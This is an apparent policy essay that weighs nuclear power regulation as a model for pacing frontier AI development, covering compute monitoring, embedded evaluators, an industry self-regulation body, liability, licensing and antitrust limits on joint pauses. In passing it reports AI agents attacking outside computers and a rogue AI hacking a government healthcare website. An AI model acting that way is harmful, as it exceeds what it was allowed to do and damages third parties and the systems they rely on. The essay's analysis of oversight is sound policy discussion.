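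AI Impacts expects social norms to transfer better than anything else. A drug company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers would have lost its standing in medicine and perhaps gone out of business. People might come to see training a forbidden model the same way. But such norms work by making companies obey rules, and a rule that separates dangerous AI from other AI is hard to write. Scientists kept geoengineering off the agenda without a law, but their field was so small that one journal editor could break the taboo. The number of papers on geoengineering then rose more than twentyfold in two years. AI research involves far too many people and too much money for a few eminent scientists to have that influence.

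AI companies can also keep more of the value they create than nuclear utilities could. Much of the benefit of replacing coal plants with reactors would have gone to people breathing cleaner air, who would have paid the utilities nothing for it. Before its share offering, Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. That figure is part of a sales pitch, but even 1% of it would be $300 billion a year, more than four times Anthropic's recent rate of revenue. A company with so much to gain has a strong reason to oppose restrictions and plenty of money to do so.

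The prospect of large profits does not always prevent a restriction. Germany's 2010 decision to keep its reactors open longer would have brought the utilities an estimated €73 billion in extra profit, but the government reversed it within a year, after Fukushima and against the utilities' wishes. This is a precedent for governments overruling an industry, but it gives no reason to expect AI companies to give up such sums voluntarily.

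Germany could also get electricity from other sources, just as refrigerator makers could switch to other chemicals when CFCs were phased out. Customers of AI companies have a partial substitute, because a halt to stronger models would leave them with the models they already use. For work that only a stronger model can do, the obvious substitute is a rival's model, which carries the same hazard. A rule that covers every company is therefore easier to bear because customers keep their existing models, but one company's restraint is less effective because its customers can switch to a rival.

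### What outsiders can see and control

Neighbours and regulators notice early when someone starts building a nuclear plant. A large data centre is also conspicuous, but AI Impacts points out that one training a powerful AI may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine. Heninger thinks regulators could deal with this by monitoring the hardware. Leading models need a lot of expensive computing power, and at several stages of the supply chain only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work.

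Anthropic's own figures weaken this reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a rule that relies on this threshold can miss some of the most capable models. Heninger expects algorithms to improve much more slowly during a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries. Slower progress would help sustain a pause already under way, but it would not help detect the first company to break it.

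A reactor also stays where its owner built it, while millions of people can use an AI model. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) criticises the popular comparison between AI and nuclear weapons partly because the harm from a model comes later, when people use it maliciously. She quotes two experts who see nothing comparable with nuclear weapons to releasing such a capability to the public. The objection applies to reactors too. The NRC can put inspectors in every American nuclear plant, but no agency can watch everything people do with a model. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but no one can recall the copies after a developer publishes a model's weights.

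Gibbons does find the comparison with weapons useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, which many people think is too much power for one person. She sees a similar danger in letting the heads of a few companies decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions.

### Competition across borders

When the United States imposed strict rules on reactors, foreign utilities had little chance to take American customers, because electricity is hard to send over long distances. An AI model, however, can serve customers on another continent, and a thief can copy it. Heninger accepts that AI research is easier to do remotely than most other research and that a finished system is easy to transmit.

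He replies that inventing a technology is much harder than copying it. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, which need educated people, capital, the rule of law and the prospect of profit. If regulation shuts down such a centre, the work usually does not reappear in a more permissive country. Russia and China approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective. The United States can also enforce its laws abroad. Swiss police, for example, arrested officials of FIFA, football's governing body, at the request of US prosecutors.

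The vaccine example is good evidence that the least cautious country won't necessarily take the lead, but it depends on that country starting well behind. Amodei's plan includes trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, which would hardly be necessary if American companies had no serious competitors in their countries.

### Models that a company uses but does not sell

Restricting the sale of a technology can also slow its development. AI Impacts argues that this happened with nuclear power after about 1970. Companies built fewer plants and tried fewer small experimental designs, so they had fewer chances to learn how to build reactors cheaply and safely. High costs then discouraged orders, which slowed the learning further.

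Unlike a reactor that stands idle without an operating licence, an AI model that hasn't been released can still teach its developer something and help build the next model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. AI doing research probably accounted for most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed. If the central estimate held, a company that released nothing for a year could still make as much progress in that year as it would have made in two years at the earlier rate.

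Sales pay for the computing that research requires, so a long ban on new products would eventually slow development, but a company with enough cash or patient investors could continue development for some time. Any restriction meant to slow the growth of capabilities would therefore have to cover how companies use models internally, as Anthropic's 14-day wait does.

### Whether the world could survive one failure

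The danger from nuclear power grows roughly in line with the number of reactors. But AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case regulation as successful as nuclear regulation would still not be enough.

The world's nuclear reactors have had about one accident on the scale of Fukushima for every 10,000 years of combined operation. If 400 AI systems failed at the same rate, there would be a failure about every 25 years. With only five systems, the chance of a failure would be about 5% over a century. People have tolerated an accident about every 25 years from nuclear power because each one did limited damage. If a single failure could kill most of humanity, even a 5% chance over a century would be very high.

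Nuclear regulators also learned from their failures. The NRC rewrote its rules after the Browns Ferry fire and Three Mile Island, neither of which killed anyone. AI developers may get similar warnings, such as the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers. But AI Impacts notes that the public does not always draw the lesson experts want. Chernobyl was a strong argument for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish them.

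The conditions behind nuclear restraint therefore apply best to known companies that run large facilities and sell to the public, and poorly to models used only inside a laboratory. The nuclear record is also no reason for reassurance about a disaster from which no one could recover. The premise is partly true, and it supports restricting what AI companies sell more strongly than controlling how fast they advance.

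### Inspectors inside the companies

Some nuclear institutions might still be worth copying. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside each AI company, and he cites the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's staff. The NRC's resident inspectors are an equally close precedent.

NRC inspectors work for the government, check a plant against written rules and belong to an agency that can close it. Anthropic invited its evaluators, although Amodei wants governments to require other companies to have such evaluators too. Anthropic could also remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on the missing evidence, but readers have to trust METR on much of the rest.

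The arrangement has already produced a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Evaluators who publish such judgements tell the public more than INPO did, which kept its ratings of nuclear plants confidential.

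At the Peach Bottom plant, accurate criticism changed little until the NRC ordered a shutdown. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could force a company to withdraw an AI model, but no law yet obliges it to act on what embedded evaluators find. For now, the evaluators can exert pressure mainly through publicity.

### An INPO for AI

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj proposes the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a blueprint for AI. He argues that the largest AI companies are hostages of one another, as reactor owners were after Three Mile Island. He mentions a rogue AI that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia, and warns that a larger accident could discredit the whole industry.

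The AI industry has one of INPO's advantages, because only a handful of companies work at the frontier and their chief executives know one another. But it lacks the backing of a shared insurer or a regulator like the NRC, and AI companies compete for customers, whereas most utilities did not when they founded INPO.

Bhardwaj writes that if one AI company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. This fear of falling behind, which reactor owners did not face, encourages companies to cut corners. INPO had to deal only with the fear of a shared disaster, which encourages companies to inspect one another. Much of what INPO asked for also paid for itself. An AI version could probably get its members to improve security and report incidents, which protect their own business, more easily than it could get them to slow down.

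It would also have to work much faster. INPO reported Peach Bottom's decline 27 months before the NRC closed the plant. According to METR figures cited in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the length of software tasks that AI can complete by itself has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, that length would grow about a hundredfold in 27 months.

Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. A limit on the pace of development that applied to every company would help the leader stay ahead, so Anthropic's support for one does not by itself show that it is making a sacrifice.

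### Liability and licensing

Making AI companies pay for the harm they cause would give them some reason to be careful. But a company that could pay at most $200 billion would bear only 40% of a $500 billion loss before going bankrupt, and no payment could make up for a catastrophe that killed most people. The nuclear industry offers a partial solution. Since 1975, every reactor owner has had to contribute after a large accident at any plant. If five AI companies of that size had to do the same, they could cover $1 trillion together, and each would have a financial reason to inspect the others.

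In the same law, passed in 1957, Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability because companies would not build reactors without a limit. But a generous cap for AI companies would remove some of the caution that liability is supposed to create.

Licensing would give the decision to a government. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that developers test their models, publish regular reports on risk and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Anthropic compares its proposal to the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models.

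Aviation regulators know a good deal about how aircraft fail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a similar proposal from OpenAI, finds that most of what would make such a system work for frontier AI does not exist yet. OpenAI described in detail how federal law should override state law, but said much less about how to measure danger, where to set thresholds and who would carry out the assessments. The AEC was in a comparable position in the 1960s, when it licensed large reactors before anyone had tested their emergency cooling.

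The timing of a licence matters as much as the test. By the time the AEC decided whether a plant could operate, its owner had already spent most of the money, which made refusal very expensive. A government that tested only finished AI models would be in the same position, and would also act too late to stop the developer from using the model for its own research. Requiring a licence to begin training would avoid both problems, but officials would have to judge a model that did not exist yet.

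### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Companies might prefer to agree among themselves on how fast to develop AI, but competition law makes this difficult. Hua and Belfield (2021) point out in *AI & Antitrust* that cooperation could make AI safer, while the law exists to keep rivals competing. The older cases give little guidance here because INPO never asked utilities to generate less electricity, and chemical companies phased out CFCs under a treaty and national laws.

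The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se and refuse to hear any justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

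Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. An association of American engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a safety argument about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product.

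He examines a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange this:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
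| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still reduces another's output |
| The companies promise one another to pause | High, and a court might find it illegal per se |
| A law requires all developers to stop at a set level of capability | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

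The details that would make a joint pause work, such as checks on compliance and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI without waiting for a signed agreement. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence includes the public replies in which the other companies' leaders supported Amodei. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Public expressions of support are much weaker evidence of a deal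 than a contract would be. But losing an antitrust case means paying triple damages, and a company's lawyers will take that into account even if the company is likely to win.

Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The first official reactions were hostile. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption, which is more than Amodei's essay had asked for. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI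 Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of the industry, called the request a ruse.

When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about an exemption, almost none wanted Congress to write one. Many of the answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) instead recommended official guidance, or a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert noted a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves companies more room than the argument over a waiver suggests.

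Guidance would help companies share safety research or agree on testing methods. It would do less for a joint slowdown, because a letter from the Justice Department does not prevent state attorneys general or customers from suing. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The law thus pushes AI companies towards acting alone or obeying a rule that binds everyone, the two forms of restraint found in the older cases.

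### The danger of restraining too much

The history of nuclear power can also be used to argue against restraint. AI Impacts estimates that limits on nuclear power have sometimes cost countries tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year. The deaths come mainly from the coal that utilities burned instead, as they did in Germany. AI Impacts overstates the effect of safety oversight when it says that oversight made American reactors ten times as expensive to build. The most expensive American reactors did cost about ten times as much as the early ones, but bad management and other causes account for part of the increase. The claim about deaths is sounder, because without the rules reactors would have replaced a good deal of coal, even if the rules caused only half of the rise in costs.

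Regulators have a persistent incentive to be too restrictive, because the public blames them if they approve something that turns out badly but rarely notices when they block something that would have done good. An AI regulator could easily face the same incentive. Its caution might harm patients waiting for a treatment that AI would have helped to find. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

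Suppose AI would eventually prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths worldwide each year. Delaying that benefit by six months would result in about 3 million more deaths, far more than anyone attributes to the German phase-out. With more than 8 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives on average if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by about 0.04 percentage points. People who put that chance at several per cent, and expect six months of safety work to reduce it noticeably, will find the delay easy to justify, while those who think the danger negligible or the extra time useless will see a repeat of the nuclear mistake.

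The comparison also depends on what researchers can do during the delay. Opponents of geoengineering blocked experiments that might have shown whether it was safe. A pause that kept researchers away from today's AI models would have a similar effect because, according to Amodei, those models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. Anthropic avoided this in November by letting smaller-scale research continue, but that is also why forecasters expect its delay to gain so little time.
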